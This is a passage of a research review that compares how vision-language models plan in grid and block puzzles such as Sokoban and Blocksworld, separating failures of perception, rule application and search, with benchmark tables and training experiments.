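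Each task also comes with four simpler questions. Three test perception by asking what is at one position, how two objects are placed relative to each other, and which of four descriptions fits the picture. The fourth tests reasoning by asking what a series of moves would lead to or, in Blocks World, whether the moves are possible.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the strongest models in the test, picked the right description of the blocks 99% of the time and judged 94% of the given plans correctly, where guessing would give 50%. Its own plans succeeded on 89% of the problems that need one move, but only 33% of those that need five and 44% of those that need seven. Search probably explains much of the gap, because judging a plan requires nearly everything else that finding one does. It may not explain all of it, because finding a plan also requires reading the second picture.

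The reasoning question also includes a picture, so a wrong answer could still come from misreading it. Wu, Zhao and colleagues therefore replaced every picture with equivalent text, and scores rose on every task. They concluded that perception was the larger weakness, although a Gemini model still did badly on the reasoning tasks when given text.

### GridProbe: four probes and a game

Zhang and colleagues extended the method in GridProbe, the benchmark they released with *Lost in the Grid* in November 2026. Its main game is Sokoban, where the player can push boxes but not pull them. They built each level by starting from a solved board and pulling the boxes away from their targets, which guarantees that a solution exists. A solver then found a solution with the fewest possible pushes. The 225 levels have one to three boxes, and half of the solver's solutions take 19 moves or more.

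The model has five tasks, each with the board as a picture or as text with one character per cell:

- **Recognition:** name the object in a marked cell.
- **Localization:** give the row and column of a marked cell.
- **Single-step prediction:** say where the player stands, where one move would take it, and what kind of move it is. The player can walk, push a box, or be blocked in one of three ways.
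- **State tracking:** give the player's position after each of 5 to 20 moves.
- **Solving:** either write the whole plan in a single turn, or play interactively, with up to three moves before the next view of the board.

Zhang and colleagues then name one main bottleneck for each model. They first check whether the model can apply the rules to a board given only in text symbols, because a model that can't would fail even with perfect perception. The single-step questions cover the five outcomes equally, three of which are blocked moves. A model that never predicts a blocked move can therefore score at most 40%, so any model that isn't reliably above 40% gets the label "rules".

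A model that passes is labeled "perception" if visual input reliably lowers its performance both in reading the board (recognition or localization) and in interactive play. All remaining models are labeled "planning", which mostly corresponds to search in this report. No test measures search directly, so this label covers whatever the other checks don't explain.

The table gives the Sokoban results in percent, from pictures and then from text.

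| Model | Locating a cell | One move | Tracking | Solving, single turn | Solving, interactive | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 99 | 82 / 80 | 87 / 84 | planning |
| GPT-6.1 | 90 / 99 | 99 / 98 | 88 / 87 | 62 / 66 | 81 / 85 | planning |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 23 / 83 | 50 / 81 | 43 / 60 | 1 / 9 | 6 / 32 | perception |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct | 30 / 81 | 29 / 29 | 2 / 3 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | rules |
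| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 11 / 25 | 21 / 22 | 1 / 3 | 1 / 0 | 0 / 0 | rules |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 6 / 25 | 24 / 30 | 2 / 30 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 5 | rules |
| MiniCPM-V 4.6 | 1 / 4 | 20 / 20 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | rules |

Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6.1 lose little or nothing by playing from pictures. They took the single-step and tracking tests only on the two smaller board sizes, so their scores on those tests are slightly inflated. The five open models, playing from pictures in a single turn, solve about as few levels as random moves, which solve 0.5%. These solving scores alone don't show how the open models' failures differ.

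Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking mostly fails at reading the grid. In 78% of the cases where it predicted the wrong outcome of a move from a picture, it also gave the wrong starting position, so it was applying the rules to a board it had misread. It has particular trouble counting rows and columns. Printing row and column numbers along the edge raised its localization score from 23% to 75%. Without the numbers, its accuracy fell from 40% on 6×6 boards to 9% on 12×12 boards.

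The other four open models fail to predict single moves even when the board is given as text. Zhang and colleagues gave them the same questions without a board, stating only what was in the two cells ahead of the player. Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct then got 98% right, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct 96% and InternVL3.5-8B 89%. These three can apply the rules but don't find the right cells on the board. MiniCPM-V 4.6 stayed at 23%, so it appears unable to apply the rules.

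### What the labels leave out

In GridProbe's single-turn Sokoban, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking solved 8.9% of levels from text and 7.6 points fewer from pictures. The gap was small partly because it couldn't exceed the text score. GridProbe also has a maze game with the same graphics but no boxes, where the player can undo every move. Playing it interactively, the model solved 84.4% from text and 46.7% from pictures, a gap of 37.7 points. A small gap on a hard task is therefore weak evidence that a model reads pictures well.

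The order of the checks also matters. InternVL3.5-8B is classified as limited by rules in the maze game because it predicted only 39% of single moves correctly from text, where guessing gives 33%. Yet it solved 66% of mazes interactively from text and 9% from pictures. Misreading the pictures lowered its score by 57 percentage points, but the classification doesn't reflect this weakness.

Some of the "rules" failures may come from answering without written reasoning. Three of the four models with that label answered directly. Of the two 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL models, which share an architecture, the one that reasons first correctly predicted 81% of moves from text, compared with 22% for the one that answers directly. A text-only Qwen model dropped from 86% to 22% when the researchers switched its reasoning off. InternVL3.5-8B reasoned and still failed, so the lack of reasoning can't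 explain every case.

In *Learning Visual Spatial Planning from Symbolic State via Modality-Gap-Aware Self-Distillation* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct also did much better than in GridProbe. It solved 58% of VSP-style mazes from a symbolic description and 24% from pictures, compared with fewer than 10% of mazes in every GridProbe condition. The mazes and prompts differ, but a model that could not apply the rules of a maze would not have reached 58%.

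A model can also read a picture correctly and then give an answer that doesn't follow from that reading. GridProbe has no separate test for this. *See, Think, Use* (2026) uses pairs of altered pictures to measure how often a model's answer follows its own reading of each one. The answers generally followed the readings, except on pictures that contradicted a common expectation.

### The same chain with blocks

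Sokoban boards are drawn from a small set of tiles, so Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on VSP's photorealistic pictures of blocks. The text version lists the blocks in each stack from bottom to top. The table shows how many points lower the scores are with pictures than with text at each stage, alongside the open model's scores for both.

| Stage | Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, picture / text | Its visual cost | GPT-6.1 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
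|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of the block at a given place | 87.3 / 100 | 12.7 | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| Place of a given block | 85.3 / 100 | 14.7 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| Whether one move is legal | 83.0 / 98.0 | 15.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Whether 3, 5 or 7 moves are legal | 76.7 / 96.0 | 19.3 | 6.0 | 0.0 |
| Finding a plan of up to 7 moves | 32.0 / 52.5 | 20.5 | 9.5 | −0.5 |

Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking loses more from using pictures instead of text at later stages of the chain, because those stages require it to read more blocks correctly. With pictures, it keeps 87% of its text score on the first question but only 61% on the planning problems, where it has to read every relevant block in two pictures. The gap in percentage points understates how much the loss grows, because the text scores also fall.

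Gemini 3.8 Flash solved all 200 planning problems from pictures. In early 2025, the best model in VSP had solved fewer than half of the problems that need five or seven moves, so this version of Blocks World no longer challenges the strongest models. GPT-6.1 scored 9.5 points lower on Blocks World when it had to work from pictures, but its drop in interactive Sokoban was too small to distinguish from zero. The drop a model shows with one kind of picture may therefore not carry over to another.

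The "rules" label doesn't apply to the block task either. When given the stacks as text, Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct and InternVL3.5-8B correctly judged 87% to 99% of single block moves. The text lists the blocks in each stack, so the models don't have to find a cell in a grid.

### Training as a check on the diagnosis

If a model is held back by poor board reading, training it to read boards should improve every later step, while the same training should do little for a model with another weakness. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training on 20,000 questions about the contents and positions of cells, with no moves, rules or plans. For Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, they trained only the vision encoder and the network that connects it to the language model. They kept the language model frozen, so any gain had to come from better reading.

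The table gives accuracy from pictures in percent. The last row adds 8,000 questions about single moves.

| Model | Training | Locating a cell | One move | Tracking | Solving Sokoban, interactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | none | 23.3 | 50.0 | 43.1 | 5.8 |
| | board reading | 90.8 | 89.3 | 67.9 | 20.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | none | 11.2 | 20.7 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| | board reading | 100.0 | 20.7 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
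| | board reading and rules | 100.0 | 84.3 | 1.5 | 0.0 |

Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking improved at every stage, including those it was not trained on. It also solved 67.1% of mazes in a single turn, up from 13.8%, although the training data contained no mazes. But it still pushed boxes into an unsolvable position in about 155 of the 225 Sokoban levels, roughly as many as before. Better reading helped it reach the boxes more often, but it did not learn where to push them.

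Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct learned to locate every cell but did not improve at anything else. With rules added, it predicted most single moves correctly but still solved nothing because it failed to track the state.

Training Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking on complete solutions hurt its performance. After 8,000 levels with the solver's answers, it solved 5.3% of levels interactively from pictures, and its score from text fell from 32.4% to 18.7%. As training continued, it reproduced the solver's answers more accurately but solved fewer new levels.

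The researchers also predicted that Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking, a model from another family, would read better but solve no more. Its localization rose from 16.7% to 92.1%, while the share of levels it solved rose only from 0.9% to 1.8%. The prediction was correct but not very risky, because the model solved only 3.1% of levels from text, so it had little to gain from better reading.

This training also made the model worse at reading other pictures. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking's score fell from 49.3% to 17.5% on VSP's own mazes, which a different program draws, and from 73.2% to 56.0% on MMStar, a general benchmark of questions about images. The training is therefore useful for testing what causes failures, but not for building a better model. Luo and colleagues found a different side effect when they first trained a model only to read the state. Its descriptions of the state came closer to those of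 a model given the true state in symbols, but its later reasoning moved further from that model's.

### Deliveries from coordinates and from a map

Games make clean tests because a program can write down every fact in the picture. Outside games, it is harder to match the written version to the picture. *DualWorldBench* (Chen, Wen and colleagues, 2026) has models plan 5 to 10 deliveries for a robot in simulated indoor and outdoor spaces. The robot can carry only a limited load and must pick up each item before delivering it. The model gets the stops as coordinates, as marks on an overhead map, or both, and lists them in the order the robot should visit them.

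A plan counts as valid if it breaks no constraint. The table also gives the ratio of each route's length to that of the shortest route that makes the same deliveries, so 1.13 means 13% longer.

| Model | Valid plans (%): text / map / both | Route length: text / map / both |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 96.8 / 98.9 / 98.4 | 1.13 / 1.39 / 1.13 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 100 / 98.4 / 100 | 1.26 / 1.54 / 1.27 |
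| Claude Opus 5 | 69.8 / 56.1 / 51.9 | 1.38 / 1.45 / 1.74 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 99.5 / 12.7 / 64.0 | 1.78 / 2.03 / 1.81 |

GPT-5.4-mini's performance drops sharply when it has only a map, while GPT-5.6-Sol makes valid plans from either input but chooses longer routes from the map. The difference between map and text results doesn't come only from having to read an image, because the map shows walls that the text leaves out, and the text gives exact coordinates that the model has to estimate from the map. Exact coordinates seem to have helped more than wall locations in choosing an efficient order of stops.

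Misread locations explain few of the invalid plans. Chen and colleagues gave each failed run a single cause and checked for location errors first, so a run with a location error and other errors was counted as a location failure. Even so, most failures came from putting pickups and deliveries in the wrong order or losing track of the state.

### What "limited by search" means

Gemini 3.8 Flash correctly predicted every individual Sokoban move from pictures, as well as every final position after up to 20 moves. It still failed 18% of the levels in a single turn and 13% interactively. It can work out where a given series of moves leads the player but doesn't always choose a series that reaches the goal.

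The search is small for a computer program. A 10×10 board has at most 64 cells inside its outer wall, so a player and three boxes have at most about 2.5 million arrangements. A program can store every arrangement it has examined. A VLM has to compare plans in its written reasoning, where it can follow only a limited number.

The failures fit this account. In interactive play, Zhang and colleagues counted 140 failed attempts by Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6.1, from pictures and text together. Of these, 131 ended in a deadlock, a position from which the level cannot be solved. Neither model had to track more than three moves before seeing the board again. They made legal pushes without checking whether the level could still be solved.

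When GPT-6.1 played from pictures in a single turn, it caused 37 deadlocks. Predicting one move and looking at the result would have been enough to rule out the pushes that caused 24 of them. In 13 of these, it had pushed a box into a corner, and in the other 11, against a wall from which the box could no longer reach a target. Only ten of the 37 took the solver's full search to recognise.

Some of GPT-6.1's failures labeled "planning" may be tracking errors. It gave the right final position in 88% of the tracking questions, or about 99% per move if errors are independent and the average question has 12.5 moves. At that rate, it would make at least one error in about 18% of 19-move sequences, so tracking could account for up to half of the 38% of levels it failed in single-turn play. Seeing the board again every three moves raised its score by 19.5 points, compared with 4.9 for Gemini 3.8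 Flash. The tracking test covers only the player's position, so a model could pass it and still lose track of a box.

Gemini 3.8 Flash got into deadlocks in 27 of the 225 levels from pictures when it played interactively, compared with 11 when it had to write a complete plan in a single turn. Interactive play allows it to push a box before it has worked out the rest of the plan. The comparison isn't exact, because another 23 of its single-turn plans ran out of moves and might have reached a deadlock later.

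Search can fail because the planner never proposes a good plan or because it proposes one and rates it too low. *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates these failures in planners with an explicit world model. In one task, the model gave a known solution a score of 0.091, where lower is better, while the best of 900 recorded candidates scored 0.33, so the planner would have chosen the solution if its search had found it. In a door-opening task, the model rated a failing action above a known solution and wrongly predicted that the door would open.

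*From Perception to Action* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence on which step fails in VLMs. It tests models up to early 2026 on CHAIN, a benchmark of 109 three-dimensional tasks. In 77 tasks, the model packs blocks of different shapes into a box without gaps. In the other 32, it assembles or takes apart puzzles made of interlocking pieces. The model sees the scene from several sides and gets new pictures after each action.

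GPT-5.2 did best, solving 22.9% of all tasks. It packed every easy box, 55% of the medium ones and 6.3% of the hard ones. Models often placed the convenient pieces first, which left the remaining space too broken up for the rest. In one failed attempt, the model began with a tall column, and every later piece had to go around it. Each placement was possible until the last piece, which didn't fit. Unlike a Sokoban player, the model can take pieces out, but doing so uses up some of its limited steps.

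No model solved more than one of CHAIN's 32 interlocking puzzles. Search is probably not the main problem, because the pieces block one another in partly hidden ways. Models couldn't identify the first piece that would come free and tried pieces almost at random. CHAIN has no text version and no separate tests of reading or prediction, so these explanations rely on the researchers' interpretation of failed attempts.

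GPT-5.2's overall score fell from 22.9% to 7.1% when it had to give a whole solution from a single picture. This setup removed both the extra views and the feedback, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of feedback alone.

Wu, Song and colleagues also tested whether Kimi-K2.5, an open model, could do better by making several attempts and choosing among them. It solved 15.5% of the packing tasks per attempt on average. Counting a task as solved if any of four attempts succeeded raised the score to only 19.4%, the same as with two attempts. Even a perfect judge choosing among the four attempts would therefore have left about four-fifths of the tasks unsolved.

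## What general knowledge of the world contributes

A planner that reads a scene badly or searches badly can still succeed if the task follows a familiar pattern. In ViPlan, direct planners solved about a third of the household tasks but fewer than a tenth of the Blocksworld ones. Merler and colleagues attribute much of that difference to general knowledge. Their explanation is plausible, but the household prompts also contain facts and rules that could account for the difference.

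### What a familiar task supplies

In ViPlan's household environment, a robot needs five actions to move a bowl from a closed drawer to the sink: go to the drawer, open it, grasp the bowl, go to the sink and put the bowl down. A person could write that list without seeing the room, and so could a language model trained on enough descriptions of people tidying kitchens, because the goal and the usual order of events determine nearly every step. The model needs the picture only for details that vary, such as whether the drawer is already open.

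ViPlan's household tasks also repeat. The simple split has five problems, each set in five different scenes or layouts, while the simple Blocksworld split has 25 separately generated problems. One household problem is to lock every door, which takes four actions, enough to go to two doors and close each one. A model that finds the right routine for this problem could solve a fifth of the split without distinguishing one home from another.

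### Counting the arrangements of blocks

General knowledge can't fill in the state of a Blocksworld problem in this way, because there are many possible arrangements and none is more usual than the others. To count them for n blocks in k labelled columns, write the blocks in a row, column by column and from bottom to top, with a divider between neighbouring columns. The start of the three-block problem, with purple in C1, yellow in C2 and red in C4, becomes

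P | Y | | R

Each arrangement corresponds to exactly one such row. The blocks can appear in n! different orders, and the k − 1 dividers can take any of the n + k − 1 places in the row, so the number of arrangements is

n! × C(n + k − 1, k − 1),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a.

| ViPlan split | Blocks | Columns | Arrangements | Pairs of different start and goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
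| Simple | 3 | 4 | 6 × 20 = 120 | 14,280 |
| Medium | 5 | 5 | 120 × 126 = 15,120 | 229 million |
| Hard | 6 | 4 | 720 × 84 = 60,480 | 3.7 billion |

Colours are also interchangeable. If the red and purple blocks swap colours in both the start and the goal, the same plan works with the two names swapped. A bowl and a drawer can't be swapped this way, because a bowl doesn't open and a drawer doesn't fit in a bowl. The goals are arbitrary, since nobody has a reason to want the red block in C1.

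A home also has a huge number of possible states, but most of them are unlikely. Books are rarely in the sink, so a guess based on what is usual will often be right. In Blocksworld, a guess at the starting arrangement would be right once in 120 tries on the simple split and once in 60,480 on the hard one. General knowledge can supply a method there, such as uncovering a block before moving it, but ViPlan's prompt already states that rule.

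### Planning with a blank picture

Merler and colleagues tested how much the images matter by rerunning InternVL3.5 38B with every view replaced by a blank image and all the text unchanged. The table gives success rates in percent for the simple, medium and hard splits.

| Role | Picture | Blocksworld | Household |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct planner | real | 40 / 8 / 0 | 44 / 8 / 20 |
| Direct planner | blank | 12 / 0 / 0 | 64 / 8 / 0 |
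| State reader | real | 100 / 88 / 60 | 8 / 4 / 0 |
| State reader | blank | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |

Without pictures, the state reader solved no tasks, as expected, since it only answers questions about pictures. The direct planner's average fell from 16% to 4% in Blocksworld and stayed at 24% in the household tasks.

The household average did not change because a gain on simple tasks offset a loss on hard ones. With the blank picture, the planner solved 16 of the 25 simple tasks, up from 11, and none of the hard ones, down from 5. Perhaps a routine is enough for a task of four to six actions, and a picture can only distract from it, while a task of 11 to 15 actions requires the planner to see the current state. But the samples are too small to be confident that either change is real. The gain on simple tasks is about 1.4 standard errors, and a drop from five to none would occur by chance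 about one time in twenty.

The blind planner also solved three simple Blocksworld tasks. The goal in the prompt states where each block has to end up, and the list of earlier moves shows which ones failed, so a planner that keeps trying to move each block straight to its goal column will sometimes succeed.

The choice of model also limits what the test can show. Among the five open models that ran the full benchmark, InternVL3.5 38B was the weakest household planner in the Plan variant without written reasoning. It averaged 24%, while Gemma-3 27B and Qwen3-VL 32B both averaged 51%. It also answered only about half of the questions about the state shown in household pictures correctly. Removing the pictures can't hurt such a model much, so the test doesn't measure how much the better planners relied on them.

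### Knowledge or text?

Replacing the picture with a blank one removes the entire state from a Blocksworld prompt but only part of it from a household prompt. The household prompt still contains the simulator's facts about objects out of view and the hint about closed containers.

This text could be enough to work out the drawer routine without knowing anything about kitchens. If the prompt places the bowl in a closed drawer, then under the listed rules the robot can't reach the bowl, opening the drawer makes its contents reachable, and the robot needs an empty hand to open it. The planner starts with many of the facts it needs and can use the rules to update them in text after each action, while the blind Blocksworld planner never learns where the blocks started.

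The model may therefore have stayed at 24% because it was using general knowledge of how household tasks usually go, or because it was using the state and rules given in its prompt. Merler and colleagues describe the test as support for the role of "non-visual task information", which covers both explanations. They then go further and conclude that household planners exploit linguistic priors, meaning general knowledge learned from text.

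The rerun by Azran and colleagues favours the prompt-based explanation, although its set-up probably differed from ViPlan's in other ways too. When GPT-4.1 no longer had the text about hidden objects, its general knowledge of bowls and cabinets didn't make up for the missing facts.

### An experiment that would separate them

Researchers could run the same household tasks with a real or a blank picture, and with or without the facts about hidden objects.

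| Picture | Facts about hidden objects | What the planner can use besides the goal and the rules |
|---|---|---|
| real | included | the picture, the facts, general knowledge |
| blank | included | the facts, general knowledge |
| real | left out | the picture, general knowledge |
| blank | left out | general knowledge |

In every condition, the planner would also see which of its earlier actions had failed. ViPlan tested only the first two conditions. A planner that still solved many tasks in the last condition would have to be relying mostly on general knowledge and a little trial and error.

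The rules would remain in the prompt, however, and a model could take the order of actions from them. The researchers could address this by replacing the names of objects and actions with made-up words, so that the robot has to get a "dax" out of a closed "wug", while keeping the facts and rules as complete as before. A planner that follows the text should do nearly as well as it did with bowls and drawers, whereas one that relies on knowledge of kitchens should do much worse.

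Including scenes in which the usual routine is wrong would also help. If the drawer is already open, for example, a planner that uses the picture should skip opening it. A planner that relies on the routine will try to open it anyway, and the action will fail in the simulator.

An 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one between 44% and 64% would require about 95 tasks per condition, nearly four times as many as a ViPlan split has.

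### When expectation replaces the picture

General knowledge leads to errors when the scene is unusual and the model answers with what is normally true. Merler and colleagues point to POPE, a benchmark of whether VLMs report objects that are not in the picture. Its adversarial questions are about missing objects that often appear with the ones shown. For example, a model shown a table with no chairs might answer that there are chairs.

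Such an error can occur even when the model perceives the scene correctly. In the depth study described earlier, a Qwen model's activations nearly always encoded which of two objects was closer, yet the model often answered wrongly because the objects' height in the image suggested the opposite. Height is usually a good clue to distance, but the pictures were chosen to be exceptions. *See, Think, Use* found that a common expectation similarly overrode what the model perceived in pictures that contradicted it.

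A related problem arises when the picture is missing altogether. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on planning with software tools. It made each of 100 solvable tasks unsolvable in four ways: by adding contradictory constraints, leaving out information, removing a tool the plan needs, or making the necessary visual evidence inaccessible. The right response is to decline, and the table shows how often each of five models did so, in percent.

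| Model | Contradictory constraints | Missing information | Missing tool | Inaccessible visual evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80 | 40 | 75 | 89 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 76 | 31 | 29 | 84 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72 | 19 | 16 | 53 |
| InternVL3.5 38B | 60 | 6 | 10 | 20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 65 | 43 | 65 | 16 |

Gemini 3 Pro declined 65% of the tasks with contradictory constraints but only 16% of those with inaccessible visual evidence, so it wasn't simply reluctant to decline. It planned almost as well as GPT-5 on the solvable tasks, producing correct complete plans for 71.3% of them compared with GPT-5's 74.5%.

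These refusal rates don't show what the models used in place of the missing evidence. Some may have assumed that the picture contained what such pictures usually contain, while others may have written a plan too vague to depend on that evidence. All five models date from 2025, and the tasks are not household tasks.

Still, InternVL3.5 38B, the model in the blank-image test, went ahead in 80% of the cases without visual evidence, so it is not surprising that it kept planning for rooms it couldn't see in ViPlan, where the prompt also gave it no option to decline.

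### Blocksworld with the words replaced

In the "mystery" version of Blocksworld, researchers replace familiar words such as "clear" and "stack" with meaningless names but keep the rules the same. The problems are given as text that includes every fact about the blocks, so perception plays no part. A symbolic planner is unaffected because it never uses the meanings of the words, so a drop in a language model's score measures how much the model depends on familiar wording.

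PlanBench, a text benchmark from 2023, made this kind of test well known. Its Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks and can each be solved in 16 steps or fewer. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) reports that replacing the names caused near-complete failure in early evaluations, and that some models solved none of the renamed problems. Critics took this as evidence that the models had been matching patterns in the words rather than planning.

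Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, gave Qwen 2.5-72B, a text model from 2024, the same 40 small Blocksworld problems five times, replacing 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and then 100% of the predicate and action names. The model's plans were valid for 67.5%, 62.5%, 47.5%, 37.5% and 40.0% of the problems, respectively. Replacing the names did not change the length of the shortest plan for any problem.

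Debnath and colleagues attribute the whole drop to how easily the model can interpret the words, which involves more than knowledge about blocks. Meaningless strings are also harder to keep apart and copy correctly. The checker rejected any plan that used an action name from outside the renamed vocabulary, so a model that had understood the problem but reverted to "stack" would have failed. The prompt also limited the model's output to the final list of actions, so it could not work out in writing what the new names meant.

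### How far the gap has closed

Corrêa and colleagues gave much harder problems to models that reason at length before answering. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from a planning competition, including Blocksworld tasks with up to 477 blocks and plans of more than 1,000 steps. For the renamed version, they replaced the names of actions, predicates and objects with random strings. The table shows how many tasks each system solved. Scorpion Maidu is a symbolic planner that won one of the competition's tracks in 2023.

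| System | Blocksworld, familiar / renamed (of 45) | All eight domains, familiar / renamed (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3 / 0 | 20 / 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19 / 3 | 157 / 93 |
| GPT-5 | 21 / 12 | 205 / 152 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28 / 25 | 161 / 142 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 35 / 39 | 233 / 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34 / 31 | 245 / 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 29 / 29 | 234 / 234 |

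After the renaming, DeepSeek-R1 solved 41% fewer tasks across all domains, GPT-5 26% fewer and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest model in the table, 6% fewer. In Blocksworld, Gemini 3 Pro solved four more tasks after the renaming. With 45 tasks per domain, a difference of three or four can easily be chance, so the two newest Gemini models show no clear gap in Blocksworld. Both solved more renamed Blocksworld tasks than the symbolic planner, which had a 30-minute limit per task.

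The models might still recognise the original puzzles after renaming. In its written reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro consistently identified the original puzzle from its structure alone in Blocksworld, Sokoban and two other domains, but never in the remaining four. Renaming lowered its score by seven tasks in each group, from 104 to 97 in the recognised domains and from 141 to 134 in the others. If recognition were keeping its score up, the drop should have been larger in the domains it didn't recognise.

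Gemini 3.1 Pro used many more reasoning tokens on the renamed tasks and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536. Meaningful names seem to reduce how much reasoning the strongest models need, though these models can manage without them if they have enough tokens.

*Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) recasts Blocksworld as a graph-rewriting problem instead of only changing the names. The paper reports that Gemini 3.0 Pro found plans close to the shortest possible in both forms. The model did somewhat worse on the graphs, probably because the framing was new to it, though it sometimes solved graph problems that were harder than their Blocksworld counterparts.

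### What this implies about transfer

A high score on renamed problems is evidence that a model can apply a transition function from its prompt to symbols with no meaning. This is easier than holding a transition function in the weights, as is using the rules in ViPlan's prompts, so success on renamed Blocksworld doesn't show that a model knows how physical objects behave.

Renaming changes the words but keeps the rules, so it also leaves open how well the model copes with unfamiliar rules. A model that recognises Blocksworld can use a method it already knows. Corrêa and colleagues saw Gemini 3.1 Pro often put every block on the table and then build the goal arrangement. This works for any arrangement as long as the table has room, but not in ViPlan's hard split, where six blocks share four columns. A stricter test would change the rules so that the familiar method fails, for example by limiting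 the number of stacks or allowing only certain colours on top of others.

A skill learned in text does not necessarily carry over to pictures. In Cohen and Mooney's shell-game training experiment, a small model that learned to track swaps in text got no better at tracking them in pictures. Some of the strongest models of late 2026 plan well from photorealistic pictures of blocks, as Gemini 3.8 Flash did on all 200 problems that Zhang and colleagues gave it. For weaker models, a good score on text problems poorly predicts how well they plan from images.

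## Keeping the state outside the model

A VLM that reads a picture well may still lose track of the state or search badly for a plan. One remedy is to give those jobs to an ordinary program. The VLM supplies facts or a description of the problem, and the program stores the state, works out what each action changes and searches for a plan. ViPlan's state readers already work this way, and their failures show that one wrong answer can make the program fail if it accepts every answer without checking.

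### The argument for dividing the work

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known argument for this division. It splits planning into two parts: knowing about actions, such as their preconditions, effects and usual order, and assembling that knowledge into a plan whose steps don't undo one another. Language models are good at supplying the knowledge because people have written so much of it down. A model's plan for a wedding can therefore look sensible even if two of its steps conflict, since the people who carry it out will resolve the conflict.

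Their evidence came from the models of the time. Only about 12% of GPT-4's plans on problems modelled on planning competitions ran without errors and reached the goal. Claude 3 Opus, the best of six models on text Blocksworld, solved 59% of 600 problems, but none when the researchers replaced the familiar words. GPT-4 also did worse at colouring a network so that no two linked points share a colour when it criticised its own answers, because it rejected correct ones.

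Kambhampati and colleagues therefore propose a loop in which the language model suggests a plan, programs check it against formal rules, and the model receives any errors and tries again. Any plan that passes is correct if the rules are correct, however unreliable the model is. The loop can still fail if the model never suggests a good plan. They also object to using language models only to translate problems into a formal language, which they think wastes the models' knowledge. Most systems that plan from images use the VLM in roughly this way, partly because translating a picture is much harder than translating a paragraph.

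### The reply from models that plan unaided

The strongest language models can now plan. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat the best symbolic planner on the competition tasks that Corrêa and colleagues set. Kambhampati and colleagues had argued that a system that takes the same time to produce every token can't reason in a principled way, but reasoning models avoid this limit by writing more tokens when a problem is harder.

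Results differed widely between domains. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best where plans repeat the same pattern of actions. In Spanner, one such domain, it solved all 45 tasks, while the best of three symbolic planners solved 38. In Miconic, a lift-scheduling domain, each of the three planners solved all 45 tasks and Gemini solved 36. In Sokoban, the best planner solved 22 and Gemini solved 15.

Symbolic planners also need far less computing power. They ran on a single processor core with 8 GiB of memory and typically finished within seconds, whereas DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics memory. They are still clearly better at finding the shortest plan. A model's plan comes with no guarantee that it is valid, so Corrêa and colleagues ran every plan through a separate checking program and discarded the invalid ones. Kambhampati and colleagues' argument for an outside checker therefore still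 holds, even though the results contradict their claim about planning.

Corrêa and colleagues gave the models every fact in PDDL. When the input is a picture, something has to write those facts down first.

### Writing the whole problem in a formal language

He, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models Cannot Plan, but Can They Formalize?*, have the VLM itself write the formal description of the problem, a role they call VLM-as-formaliser. People supply a domain file with the predicates and action rules. The VLM receives pictures of the scene and a goal in words, and writes a problem file with the objects, the initial facts and the goal. Fast Downward, the planner that ViPlan also uses, then searches for a plan.

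He and colleagues compared five ways of producing the problem file:

- The VLM writes the file in one step.
- The VLM describes the scene in ordinary language, then writes the file.
- The VLM lists the objects and the relations between them, then turns the list into the file.
- The VLM lists the objects, a program generates every possible fact about them, and the VLM marks all the facts true or false at once.
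- The VLM does the same, but judges each fact in a separate call.

They also ran a direct planner for comparison. One of their three test sets, Blocksworld-Real, has 102 problems with real blocks and plans averaging 12 steps. A camera on a robot arm moved around the blocks, and the model received four of its frames, some of them blurred or with blocks hidden. ALFRED-Multi has 150 household tasks from a simulator, with four to six pictures each. Often no single picture shows everything the model needs.

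The formaliser pipelines beat the direct planner on all three sets, with both GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-VL 235B. Every file was valid PDDL, so the errors were in the content. The models left out true facts more often than they added false ones. In one pipeline, Qwen3-VL's files contained less than 6% of the facts that were true at the start.

Leaving out a fact can make planning fail. A block standing alone on the table needs two facts, "on the table" and "clear", and the VLMs often wrote only one. Without "clear", the planner can neither move the block nor uncover it, as happened with the orange block in ViPlan. He et al. suggest that extra facts mainly make a plan less efficient, but a false "clear" can also lead to an illegal move.

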